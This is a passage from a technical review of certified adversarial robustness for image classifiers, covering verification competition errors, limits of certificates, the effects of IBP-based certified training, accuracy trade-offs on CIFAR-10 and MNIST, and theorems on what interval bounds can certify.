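| Tool | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
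| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| αβ-CROWN | 1 |

Agate, an early prototype, had a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. It received 661 penalties on the sentence benchmark safeNLP, where other tools found valid counterexamples for 662 inputs. Most of Agate's penalties were therefore probably for correct verdicts with faulty counterexamples. NeuralSAT (86) and nnenum (54) also received most of their penalties on safeNLP.

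All the penalties for SuperSimple, CORA and αβ-CROWN came from SAT ReLU or the competition's version of SoundnessBench, the two benchmarks designed to test verifiers. This suggests that such tests find faults that ordinary benchmarks miss, although the table doesn't show which penalties were for false claims of robustness.

The list can also miss false claims of robustness, because it leaves out those that no other tool disproved. The organisers are considering using known answers where they exist. In the longer term, they want tools to supply every verdict of robustness with a proof that a separate program could check.

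### A constant prediction can still be wrong

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that a certificate shows only that the prediction stays constant, not that it is correct or that the system is secure. This limit remains even if the verifier and the computer make no errors. Their example is a classifier that gives every input the same label, which would pass every robustness test but be useless.

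On a test set, researchers know the correct labels and can exclude inputs that the network gets wrong. A deployed system has no correct label to compare with, so it can certify a wrong prediction. Suppose an attacker changes a picture of a 3 by up to 0.3 per pixel, and the network classifies it as an 8. The system then checks the altered picture at ε = 0.1 and correctly proves that the network classifies every image within that distance as an 8, even though the picture is of a 3. If the attacker had stayed within 0.1, the original picture would have been within the certified distance, so the network would have given both pictures the same label.

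A certificate for one type of distance may also guarantee little under another. If every pixel value can change, a certificate for straight-line distance r covers changes of only up to r/√n each, where n is the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image and r = 0.5, that is about 0.009, or 2.3 brightness levels out of 255. Conversely, a certificate that allows every pixel value to change by up to 8/255 does not cover a larger change to a single pixel. Neither type normally covers a small rotation, which can change many pixel values a lot while leaving the picture easy to recognise.

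A certificate covers only certain changes to the input, so it doesn't address threats such as an attacker planting a hidden trigger during training or stealing the model. Cullen and colleagues warn that certificates can also help attackers by revealing regions that contain no adversarial examples, which attackers can then skip in their search. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. That would help mainly against outsiders, since anyone with the network's weights can compute many kinds of certificate themselves.

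Cullen and colleagues accept that certificates give partial protection, but they worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other safeguards. They present this as a risk and do not measure how often it happens. Their criticism is mostly about how people describe and use certificates. It does not undermine the proofs, and a sound certificate still rules out every attack within the perturbation ball.

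Stating the scope along with the result helps prevent false reassurance. For Kaulen's ordinary CNN-7, a careful claim would be that αβ-CROWN proved that the prediction stays correct for 66.04% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images when no pixel value changes by more than ε = 2/255, provided that rounding does not alter the result. This claim does not cover rotated images, larger changes or pictures from another source.

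## What does training against a loose certificate do to a model?

A verifier could handle Kaulen's networks partly because their training loss included a certificate's bound. This training raises the bound by changing the network's weights. Some changes make the network more robust, but others only make its robustness easier to prove, and these can raise a loose bound a lot.

### Two substitutes for the worst case

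Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss on the training images. With two classes and a margin m, the usual loss is

ln(1 + e^(−m))

The loss is close to 0 when the margin is large and positive, and it rises as the margin falls. With more than two classes, the formula has one exponential term for each wrong class.

Ideally, robust training would put the worst-case margin into this formula. That margin is too hard to compute, so adversarial training uses the margin at the worst input that an attack finds, and certified training uses the certificate's lower bound. Because a lower margin means a higher loss, the inequality for margins turns around:

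adversarial loss ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ certified loss

In their first 2018 paper, Raghunathan and colleagues argued that minimising the certified loss, an upper bound on the worst-case loss, is safer than minimising the adversarial loss. The adversarial loss is too low when the attack misses the worst case, so the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) can move towards networks that only defeat that attack. A loose certificate instead makes the certified loss too high, so the optimiser tends to move away from networks where the certificate is loose.

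The small networks g and f show the strength of this argument and its drawback. Both have an IBP bound of −0.7, but g is robust, while f has a narrow drop that PGD usually misses. The PGD column gives the average loss over random starting points, with one start per attack.

| Network | True worst-case loss | Average PGD loss | IBP loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| g (robust) | 0.55 | 0.46 | 1.10 |
| f (vulnerable) | 1.10 | 0.41 | 1.10 |

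Adversarial training would favour f, the vulnerable network. IBP training would not, but it would penalise g just as heavily as f. An optimiser that avoids every function with a loose bound also avoids the harmless ones.

### A harmless weight

Adding an adjustable weight w to g shows what this avoidance costs. Let the margin be

0.3 + w × [ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s)], for s between −1 and 1 and w ≥ 0.

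The original g has w = 1. The expression in brackets is never negative, and it is 0 whenever s is at most −0.5, so the true worst-case margin is 0.3 for every w. At the original input, s = 0, the margin is 0.3 + 0.5w, so a larger w makes the network more confident there without reducing its worst-case margin.

IBP allows the expression in brackets to be as low as −1, so its bound is 0.3 − w. The certificate passes only if w is below 0.3, which reduces the margin at s = 0 from 0.8 to less than 0.45. The triangle relaxation allows a minimum of only −0.25, so its bound is 0.3 − 0.25w, which would have certified the network at w = 1.

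Minimising the IBP loss keeps shrinking w even after the certificate passes. The loss is 1.10 at w = 1, 0.69 at w = 0.3 and 0.55 at w = 0, so training on it alone drives w to 0, which removes the pair of neurons. Adding the ordinary loss at s = 0 favours a larger w, but w still ends at 0 unless the ordinary loss is weighted more than twice as heavily as the IBP loss. A triangle loss also pushes w down, though its slope at w = 0 is only a quarter as steep as the IBP loss's. The true worst-case loss does not depend on w.

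The network still classifies the first image correctly with a smaller margin, but other images may depend on the same weight. Suppose a second image has the same margin function except that the constant is −0.2 instead of 0.3. Its worst-case margin is −0.2, so it is vulnerable whatever w is. At w = 1, the network classifies the unaltered second image correctly, with a margin of 0.3. If training lowers w below 0.3 to certify the first image, which was already robust, the margin on the unaltered second image falls below −0.05 and the network misclassifies it.

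### The 2018 cross-test

Raghunathan and colleagues' first certificate was easy to train against. It is the margin on the unaltered image minus a penalty that depends only on the weights and ε. Each pair of classes has its own penalty, so the ten digits have 45, and training adds these to the ordinary loss. The researchers used the dual form of their semidefinite program, in which every trial solution gives a valid bound. The optimiser could therefore improve the trial solution and the weights together, and training ended with a nearly optimal certificate. Computing the certificate for a network trained another way took about eight hours.

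In a comparison of five MNIST networks, each with 500 hidden units, at ε = 0.1, PGD caused only 11% error on an adversarially trained network, but the certificate's upper bound was far higher. On the network trained with the certificate, PGD caused 15% to 16% error, and the guaranteed upper bound was 35%. The guarantee came with slightly higher error under attack, although 11% is only a lower bound on the adversarially trained network's worst-case error.

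Meanwhile, Zico Kolter and Eric Wong had developed a way to train on a linear relaxation, and they supplied a network of the same design. Raghunathan and colleagues then ran both certificates on both networks. Certified error is the share of test digits that a certificate fails to prove robust, so it is an upper limit on the true error.

| Network | PGD error | Certified error, semidefinite | Certified error, linear |
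|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| Trained on the linear bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

Each network had adapted to the certificate it was trained against. The semidefinite certificate proved the first network robust on at least 65% of digits, while the linear certificate proved only 1%. On the second network, the linear certificate proved 74% robust and the semidefinite one only 7%. A researcher who used just one certificate would have concluded that the network trained against it was fairly robust and the other almost defenceless.

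Raghunathan and colleagues found that 20% of neurons were unstable in the network trained on the linear bound, compared with 75% in the other network. The difference shows that the first network adapted to the linear proof, because training can tighten a linear bound by adjusting the weights so that more neurons stay in one state.

Both networks were more robust than their own certificates had shown. The newer semidefinite relaxation, which neither network had trained on, bounded the error of each at 20%.

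### Fewer switching neurons

Larger and more recent networks show the same effect on switching. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues added random noise to each image 50 times, staying inside the perturbation ball, and counted the neurons that changed state. This count is a lower bound on the number of unstable neurons, because some may switch only at points the samples missed, and IBP gives an upper bound. In a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP at ε = 2/255, between 0.97% and 1.26% of neurons were unstable. With MTL-IBP, which relies much less on the IBP bound, the range was 1.53% to 3.42%.

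Training against a certificate explains only part of the drop in unstable neurons. On MNIST, adversarial training, which uses no bound, also left far fewer of them than ordinary training did. Certified training reduced the number further, and at ε = 0.1 the IBP network had about a third as many as a network trained with EDAC, an improved form of adversarial training.

Fewer unstable neurons usually mean fewer linear regions in the perturbation ball and a less fragmented loss surface. Branch and bound then has fewer cases to check, but attacks also work better, because the gradient at one point is a better guide to the rest of the ball. This may be one reason attack accuracy and certified accuracy are almost equal for networks trained with IBP.

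A stable neuron can still be useful, because it can be on for one image and off for another. A network whose neurons are all stable within each ball can therefore respond differently to different images. It cannot bend inside a ball, though, even though a bend can be harmless, as g shows.

### Weights with matching signs

IBP training also restricts the signs of the weights. IBP loses precision when contributions of opposite sign cancel. In their analysis of IBP training, Mao and colleagues showed that IBP is exact for a network of two linear layers if and only if, for every input and output, the contributions through all the hidden units have the same sign.

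This is a severe restriction. Suppose a network with no zero weights computes both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. Three of the four connections between inputs and outputs are positive and one is negative, and two layers can't produce that pattern without some cancellation, whatever the signs of their weights. Without cancellation, the signs of any three connections between two inputs and two outputs determine the sign of the fourth. With ten inputs and ten outputs, a designer can choose only 19 of the 100 signs freely.

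Mao and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, each small step that reduces the extra loss from the IBP ranges also makes the bounds tighter relative to the true output range. They saw the same effect in experiments on ReLU networks. In a small CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP, tightness rose with ε to 0.98, where 1 means IBP is exact. PGD training barely changed tightness.

The restriction also limits how much a network gains from extra layers. Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 and measured how many *training* images IBP could certify. The share peaked at seven layers and then fell, although deeper networks have more capacity and should fit the training images at least as well. Tightness began to rise again as the share fell. They concluded that IBP training restricts deeper networks more strongly. Widening the networks, up to 16 times the standard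 width, kept improving the result, but by less each time.

The evidence suggests that neither such tight bounds nor the restriction that comes with them is necessary for robustness, at least to small perturbations. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues found that at the smaller ε for each dataset, certified accuracy was highest in the networks with the lowest tightness, which was close to 0. They measured certified accuracy with a branch-and-bound verifier, which can make up for loose initial bounds. At larger ε the pattern was less clear, and carelessly relaxing the restriction could reduce certified accuracy.

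### Inactive neurons and smaller weights

The evidence on inactive neurons is mixed. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) identified an imbalance between on and off neurons as one of two problems in IBP training. The imbalance probably arises because a neuron that is off throughout the perturbation ball always outputs 0 and adds no width to the next layer's ranges, while a neuron that is always on passes its full range forward. Switching neurons off is therefore an easy way to tighten the bound, but it leaves less of the network for classification.

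*CTBENCH* complicates this account. In an ordinary MNIST network, an unaltered digit activates about 43% of the neurons. At ε = 0.1, MTL-IBP left fewer neurons active than IBP did, yet its network was more accurate and slightly more digits could be certified. At ε = 0.3, MTL-IBP kept more neurons active than IBP. On CIFAR-10 with a large ε, no certified method kept more neurons active than IBP. Having few active neurons may therefore hurt a model only on harder tasks.

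*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* also found that IBP ranges grow explosively in an untrained network. At the start of training, the loss may reflect the slack in the bound far more than the network's behaviour. Designers usually respond with a warm-up period that raises ε gradually from 0 to its target. In *CTBENCH*, the warm-up took the first 20 of 70 passes through the MNIST data.

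Certified training should also favour smaller weights, because they produce narrower IBP ranges. In the example with w, training shrinks the weight to 0. The evidence for full-sized networks is less direct. *CTBENCH* adds a penalty on the absolute size of the weights to the training loss and tunes it for each method, including adversarial training, so small weights in those networks could come from the penalty as well as from the certificate. Measuring tightness wouldn't settle the question either, because tightness doesn't change when all the weights shrink by the same factor.

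A designer can also train for provability directly. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) does this for networks that stand in for a complicated function inside an optimisation problem. A mixed-integer solver has to search such a network for its best output, and loose ranges and unstable neurons slow the search. Tsay added penalties on the width of the ranges, the number of unstable neurons, and the gap between the relaxed and exact problems at the training points. The solver ran up to 10,000 times faster, and the networks stayed competitive in accuracy.

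These networks face no attacker, so any accuracy they lose comes only from making the computation easier. The third penalty is particularly relevant to loose certificates because it directly penalizes the slack. In the example with w, even this penalty would shrink the weight, because the slack of the triangle bound is 0.25w. Tsay's results show that training can sometimes reduce a network's slack with little loss of accuracy, but they come from approximating functions, not from classifying images.

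### Shared failures and unfamiliar images

Networks trained with different certified training methods tend to lack certificates for the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six such networks on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 2/255, and all six lacked a certificate for 2,350 of the images. If each network had failed at the same rate but independently of the others, the expected number would have been about 35.

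The researchers suggest that some images are intrinsically hard. For example, any classifier could fail on a nearly ambiguous picture. But all six training methods use IBP in some form, so they may also share a bias against the features needed to classify those images. The overlap alone is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

Certified training can also change how a network handles images outside the perturbation ball. Mao and colleagues tested their MNIST networks on 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, that were not used in training. Certified training gave better results than ordinary training on many of them but did badly on changes in brightness. It did better than adversarial training on images reduced to their edges and worse on images with an added stripe. The certificates don't guarantee these gains, because the corruptions can change pixel values by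 much more than ε.

### Verifier-specific behaviour

*Verifier-specific behaviour*, in which a network looks robust under the certificate it trained on but much less robust under another, is still common. *CTBENCH* includes a modern counterpart to the 2018 cross-test, with CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255. CROWN-IBP, a method for both training and verification, computes the early ranges with IBP and then applies a linear relaxation to the final output. MN-BaB is a branch-and-bound verifier.

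| Training method | Certified by IBP | Certified by CROWN-IBP | Certified by MN-BaB | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% | 56.10% |
| CROWN-IBP | 49.92% | 54.86% | 57.11% | 57.28% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% | 67.69% |

The MTL-IBP network is robust on at least 64.41% of the images, and the IBP network on at most 56.10%. Yet the IBP network scores far better under the IBP certificate, so a designer who used that certificate to choose between them would pick the less robust network.

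The disagreement nearly disappears when both verifiers search through cases. Mao and colleagues ran MN-BaB and a similar tool, OVAL, on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 2/255. Both certified 6,436 images, neither certified 3,549, and they disagreed on only 15. The two tools rest on the same principles, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but it suggests that search removes most of the dependence on a particular relaxation. A likely reason, based on Troxell and colleagues' classification of verifiers, is that the quality of a single-pass relaxation depends entirely on its tightness, whereas a search can compensate for a loose bound by examining more cases.

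Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *Cascading Robustness Verification*, propose a way to handle inputs that faster verifiers fail to certify. Their method starts with the verifier that needs the least compute and moves on to a more demanding one only if the first fails. One valid proof is enough, so the combined method certifies every input that any of its verifiers certifies. It is sound if all its verifiers are sound, but a single faulty one can add false certificates.

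The 2018 comparison used two types of MNIST network, one trained with a semidefinite penalty and the other with a linear bound. In a later test at ε = 0.1, a linear certificate proved 42% of digits robust on the first and 82% on the second. The newer semidefinite certificate proved 88% on each, as did a cascade of the linear certificate followed by the semidefinite one, so the apparent difference between the networks came from the linear verifier.

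For these two networks, the cascade's main benefit was speed. The semidefinite certificate took an average of 329 minutes per digit, while the cascade took 191 minutes on the first network and 59 on the second. The cascade's times are 329 minutes multiplied by the share of digits that the linear certificate did not certify, which was 58% on the first network and 18% on the second. They leave out the linear certificate's own running time, which is much shorter.

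In a harder test, the cascade also certified more inputs. The linear certificate alone proved 14% of the digits robust, the semidefinite one 22%, and the two together 36%, so the two sets did not overlap. Maleki and colleagues attribute this to the semidefinite solver, which often failed to finish properly on difficult inputs. Some of the gain therefore came from working around a numerical problem rather than from combining two kinds of proof.

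The exact percentages may be unreliable. Raghunathan and colleagues' linear certificate had proved only 3% of digits robust on the network with the semidefinite penalty, far below the 42% here. The main results are all even percentages, which would fit a sample of only 50 digits, but sampling alone could hardly explain such a large difference. The experiments also left out branch-and-bound verifiers, so they don't show that a cascade of relaxations is better than a complete verifier. In *CTBENCH*, Mao and colleagues had already combined the two approaches by running IBP and CROWN-IBP first, then using MN-BaB only on the remaining images.

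Combining verifiers gives a fairer measurement of a finished network, but it doesn't change the network's weights. If IBP training has reduced w to 0, a triangle certificate will confirm that the network is robust, but the margin at s = 0 will still be 0.3 instead of 0.8. Keeping the larger margin requires changing the training loss.

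## How much performance is lost, and is the loss unavoidable?

A network trained against a certificate usually classifies fewer unaltered images correctly than a normally trained one. Part of this lost accuracy may come from making the network robust, and part from making its robustness provable. Adversarial training helps separate the two because it aims for robustness without a proof.

### The price of robustness and the price of provability

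The table below adds standard training and the share of undecided images to the *CTBENCH* results that Mao and colleagues obtained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, all with the seven-layer network CNN-7:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.27% | – | – | – |
| PGD (adversarial) | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% | about 72% |
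| MTL-IBP (certified) | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 3.28% |
| IBP (certified) | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 0.11% |

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 2.60 percentage points. MTL-IBP, which mixes an IBP loss with a PGD loss, lowers it by another 9.85 points, and pure IBP lowers it by 11.33 points more than MTL-IBP does. At this ε, most of the lost clean accuracy therefore comes from training for provable robustness. More cautious training shrinks the undecided group but also lowers accuracy.

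The last step, from MTL-IBP to pure IBP, is a poor exchange because it reduces the share of undecided images by 3.17 points but lowers certified accuracy by 8.42 points. Mao and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the strength of certified training. Relaxing it improved both clean and certified accuracy at first, but beyond a certain point certified accuracy fell sharply while clean accuracy kept rising.

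The effect on robustness is less certain, because the PGD network's 72.41% is only an upper limit. The PGD network is less robust than the MTL-IBP network if more than about 11% of the images on which the attack failed are in fact vulnerable, and more robust if fewer than about 6.5% are. Plain adversarial training has held up well against stronger attacks, so it seems more likely that the PGD network is more robust.

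Comparisons between certified accuracy and ordinary clean accuracy can make provability look more costly than it is. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, set a certified accuracy of about 60% on CIFAR-10 against standard accuracies above 95%. The corresponding gap in *CTBENCH*, between 91.27% and 64.41%, has four parts:

- **2.60 points** are clean accuracy lost in adversarial training.
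- **16.26 points** are images that the PGD network gets right until an attack alters them.
- **4.72 points** are attack accuracy lost by switching from PGD to MTL-IBP.
- **3.28 points** are images left undecided on the MTL-IBP network.

Only the last two parts, which total 8.00 points, can be attributed to provability. That total is an upper bound, because the PGD network may have vulnerabilities that the attack missed.

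The measured loss also depends on the baseline. *VanillaBench* (2026), which measures the clean accuracy lost by 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, takes its baselines from leaderboards of standard accuracy and from the papers that introduced each architecture. Against a standard accuracy of 95%, the PGD network's loss would be 6.33 points instead of 2.60.

### Larger perturbations

At ε = 8/255, the price of provability shows up almost entirely in clean accuracy. EDAC is the improved form of adversarial training.

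| Training method | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (adversarial) | 78.71% | 35.93% | about 0% |
| EDAC (adversarial) | 78.95% | 42.48% | about 0% |
| MTL-IBP (certified) | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| IBP (certified) | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |

The PGD and MTL-IBP networks have nearly equal attack accuracy, but the MTL-IBP network's clean accuracy is 24.43 points lower. A likely reason is that MTL-IBP relied much more on the IBP bound here. When Mao and colleagues tuned the method, they gave the bound 40% to 60% of the weight in the mixed loss, compared with 1% to 5% at ε = 2/255.

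On MNIST the loss is small. At ε = 0.1, the certified method TAPS reached 99.16% clean accuracy and 98.52% certified accuracy, compared with 99.50% clean accuracy for standard training. At ε = 0.3, its certified accuracy of 93.95% was higher than the PGD network's attack accuracy of 93.83%. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy and attack accuracy is an upper bound, so the TAPS network is definitely more robust than the PGD network on these test images.

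Randomized smoothing does not avoid the loss for this type of perturbation. The best smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier in Mao and colleagues' comparison had 51.98% certified accuracy at ε = 2/255, with 65.47% clean accuracy. At ε = 8/255, no smoothed classifier in the comparison exceeded 14.57% certified accuracy.

Much larger adversarially trained networks do far better than CNN-7. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed to be easy to certify, reports a best attack accuracy of 74% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. That network trained on 300 million artificial images and used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its designers predict that attack accuracy will level off at about 90%, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. The 74% is not certified, and the difference from CNN-7 reflects more data and computation as well as the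 lack of a proof.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

A single pair of clean and certified accuracies can misrepresent a training method, because most methods have settings that trade one for the other. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared *Pareto fronts*. A configuration is on the front if no other configuration tried is at least as good on both measures and better on one.

They searched for good settings automatically, with 300 training runs per method on each benchmark. They used quick relaxations to estimate certified accuracy during the search, then ran αβ-CROWN on the most promising networks. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with those of Mao and colleagues for the same CNN-7 architecture. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. SABR applies IBP to a small box inside the perturbation ball.

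| Method | ε | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2/255 | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2/255 | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| IBP | 8/255 | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | 8/255 | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
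| SABR | 8/255 | 52.71% / 35.34% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |

CROWN-IBP, one of the older methods, gained the most at ε = 2/255. Its clean accuracy rose by 8.73 points and its certified accuracy by 3.83, which halved MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to shifting gradually from the ordinary loss to the certified loss during training, a step that later studies had dropped. Some of the drop in accuracy seen in earlier comparisons was therefore due to poor tuning and was avoidable.

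At ε = 8/255, tuning raised clean accuracy for three of the four methods but barely moved the best certified accuracy. All four contributed to the combined front, with modest differences between them. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at large perturbations has stalled since the first IBP-based methods.

That conclusion applies to methods based on IBP. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) includes SortNet in its comparison, a network whose design limits how fast its outputs can change. At ε = 8/255, SortNet has 54.84% clean accuracy and 40.39% certified accuracy, about five points more than MTL-IBP certifies at a similar clean accuracy. The images therefore don't impose the ceiling near 35%. SortNet has no such advantage at ε = 2/255, where its certified accuracy is 56.94%.

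The loss in accuracy at ε = 2/255 is still shrinking. The same comparison lists CC-DIST with 81.55% clean and 64.60% certified accuracy. The ordinary CNN-7 that Kaulen trained for the 2026 verification competition reached 83.54% and 66.04%, even with timeouts counted as failures. Its clean accuracy is only 5.13 points below that of the PGD network in *CTBENCH*, but the PGD network did not go through the same search, so a better-tuned one might widen the gap again.

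Most of these figures are probably too high. Researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using test-set results, which favours settings that happen to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same in their main study to keep their results comparable. They then repeated the CIFAR-10 search, using a fifth of the training images for tuning and keeping the test set for the final evaluation. At ε = 2/255, every resulting front was strictly worse than the one tuned on the test set, and at ε = 8/255 almost all were. Unless they retrained the networks on all the training images afterwards, part of the drop may come from having less training data.

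When Kaulen and colleagues retrained their networks with three random seeds, the standard deviation was as high as 0.5 points. The gap of 0.10 points between SABR and MTL-IBP in certified accuracy at ε = 2/255 is therefore weak evidence that either method is better.

### Can a network be accurate and easy to certify?

Better tuning shows that some of the loss was avoidable, but not whether all of it is. In *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved that IBP can certify networks complex enough to be accurate, provided the networks can be as large as necessary.

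Their theorem applies to any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance δ above zero. It guarantees that there is a ReLU network whose lower and upper IBP bounds, for every box of inputs in the region, are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on that box. A single point counts as a box, so the network also approximates the function itself.

The small network g shows how this is possible. Its original form is 0.3 + ReLU(s + 0.5) − ReLU(s), for which IBP gives a bound of −0.7. The same function can take another form:

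g(s) = 0.8 − ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(s + 0.5))

IBP now proceeds as follows:

1. The inner ReLU outputs between 0 and 1.5.
2. Subtracting this from 0.5 gives a range from −1 to 0.5.
3. The outer ReLU reduces the range to 0 to 0.5.
4. The margin lies between 0.3 and 0.8, which is exact.

The function's output is the same at every input, but the slack has fallen from 1.0 to zero. In the earlier example with an adjustable weight w, the same rewrite gives a bound of 0.3 for every w, so training would no longer need to shrink the weight. The new form needs a second hidden layer, which cuts off values that are too large before IBP can add them up.

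Baader and colleagues use this clipping throughout their proof. They divide the function into thin horizontal slices, build each slice from local bumps, and clip the result so that its IBP range never exceeds the slice's height. For any box, at most two slices add error to the lower end of the range and at most two to the upper end. Making the slices thin enough keeps the total error below δ.

In principle, then, any accurate and robust network has a counterpart that is about as accurate and that IBP can certify. Baader and colleagues argue that if training does not find this counterpart, either the network was too small or the optimiser failed. Their theorem does not establish how large the counterpart must be or how to train it.

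The size of the network that the theorem constructs could be a serious obstacle. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extended the theorem from ReLU to most common activation functions, but both constructions grow exponentially with the size of the input domain. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, even a grid with two cells per value has 2³⁰⁷² cells.

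Wang and colleagues also proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient general construction exists. A single IBP pass through the new network would give the approximate output range of the original, so a fast way to build the new network would also be a fast way to approximate the range of any network. Under the same assumption, that problem is harder than the NP-complete problems. This result is about the worst case when converting arbitrary networks, and it leaves open whether training can find a certifiable classifier of reasonable size for ordinary images.

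### What interval bounds cannot certify

Mirman and colleagues proved a result that seems to contradict the approximation theorem. They considered three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, with the middle point in one class and the outer two in another. They showed that no ReLU network, however large, allows IBP to certify all three points at every ε below 1.

A network with two neurons shows what the theorem means. Let the score be positive for the middle class and negative for the outer class, and choose r between 0 and 1:

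f(s) = 1 − [ReLU(s − r) + ReLU(−s − r)] / (1 − r)

The score is 1 between −r and r, and falls to 0 at s = −1 and s = 1. The network is therefore robust at all three points for every ε below 1. But IBP certifies the middle point only when ε is below (1 + r)/2, because it adds the largest outputs of both neurons even though the two neurons are never on at the same time.

With r = 0.9, IBP certifies all three points up to ε = 0.95. Increasing r to 0.99 raises this limit to 0.995, but the slope outside the flat part increases from 10 to 100, and the limit never reaches 1 however much r increases.

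Mirman and colleagues' proof also covers every other network. They proved that when a ReLU network gives the same output at two points, IBP's range for some smaller interval strictly between them includes that output. The score must change sign at −1 and 1, so it is 0 at both. IBP therefore cannot exclude a score of 0 on that smaller interval, and the certificate fails at some ε below 1.

The impossibility theorem thus requires certificates right up to the distance at which the perturbation balls of different classes touch. At any fixed ε below that distance, the approximation theorem applies and a certifiable network exists, so the two results are compatible. The impossibility theorem doesn't by itself explain a loss of accuracy at ε = 2/255.

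A second theorem from the same paper holds at a fixed ε, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The data are points spaced two units apart on a line, with alternating classes. At ε = 0.5, IBP cannot certify any such network on nine or more of these points, although a network with one hidden layer can be robust on all of them. The rewritten form of g needed an extra layer for a similar reason.

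Relaxations tighter than IBP have limits too. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows that they can analyse more functions of one variable exactly than IBP can, and can do so for exponentially more networks that compute the same function. But for some simple functions of several variables, no ReLU network has an exact bound under any relaxation that treats neurons one at a time. These include convex, piecewise linear functions that never decrease as an input rises, such as the maximum of two numbers.

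This result assumes the network must reproduce the function exactly and the bound must be exact on every box. If small errors are allowed, the approximation theorem applies again. In their study of joint relaxations, Mao and colleagues also showed that adding a moderate number of well-chosen ReLU neurons can make such a relaxation exact, which is impossible for methods that relax one neuron at a time.

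These theorems suggest that a certifiable network may need many more neurons, or a different arrangement of them, to compute the same function. None of them implies that it must be less accurate at a fixed, moderate ε.

### Are the networks too small?

Raghunathan and colleagues considered this explanation in 2018. They trained a network with one hidden layer against their semidefinite certificate, and PGD caused 16% error on it at ε = 0.1. A much larger, four-layer network with adversarial training had a worst-case error of 11% under several attacks, even at ε = 0.3.

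However, their adversarially trained network of the same small design had a PGD error at ε = 0.1 only five points lower than the certified network's. They concluded that most of the gap to the four-layer network came from the lack of depth, not from how conservative the certificate was.

Kolter and Wong's results suggest that network design matters. When they trained against a linear certificate, the guaranteed upper limit on error was 26% with one hidden layer and 5.7% with a four-layer convolutional network. But Raghunathan and colleagues' estimate covers only the 16% error that PGD caused. It leaves out the gap between that figure and the 35% their certificate allowed, and much of that gap later turned out to come from the looseness of the certificate.

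Small network size explains the recent CIFAR-10 results less well. All the *CTBENCH* networks in the tables above share one architecture with more than 10 million parameters, yet their accuracies differ widely. A certifiable network might still need more capacity than an adversarially trained one, but adding layers has not provided it so far. The share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers.

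Wider networks help somewhat. Kaulen and colleagues tested five architectures at ε = 2/255, and the wide version of CNN-7 did well across the whole trade-off curve. But the ordinary CNN-7 made up more than half of the front for SABR, and a five-layer network appeared on the fronts for MTL-IBP and CROWN-IBP. They used a shorter verification limit of 300 seconds, which may have favoured the smaller networks. The tests also covered a narrow range of sizes, so much larger networks might still help.

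### Is there too little data?

More training images improve certified accuracy, but by a limited amount. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) added images generated by a diffusion model to the CIFAR-10 training set. Certified accuracy rose by up to 5.28 points, and the best result at ε = 8/255 was 41.78%.

The gains were largest for networks that did much better on training images than on test images. Adding one, five or ten million generated images closed most of that gap. Once a network does about equally badly on both sets, a shortage of data is no longer the main problem.

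*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about networks that rely on Lipschitz bounds. These networks underfit, meaning they cannot learn even their training images well. The paper suggests that generated images help because they are easier to classify on average, so the network uses a smaller share of its capacity on outliers and images near the decision boundary. Training on generated images alone made the results worse.

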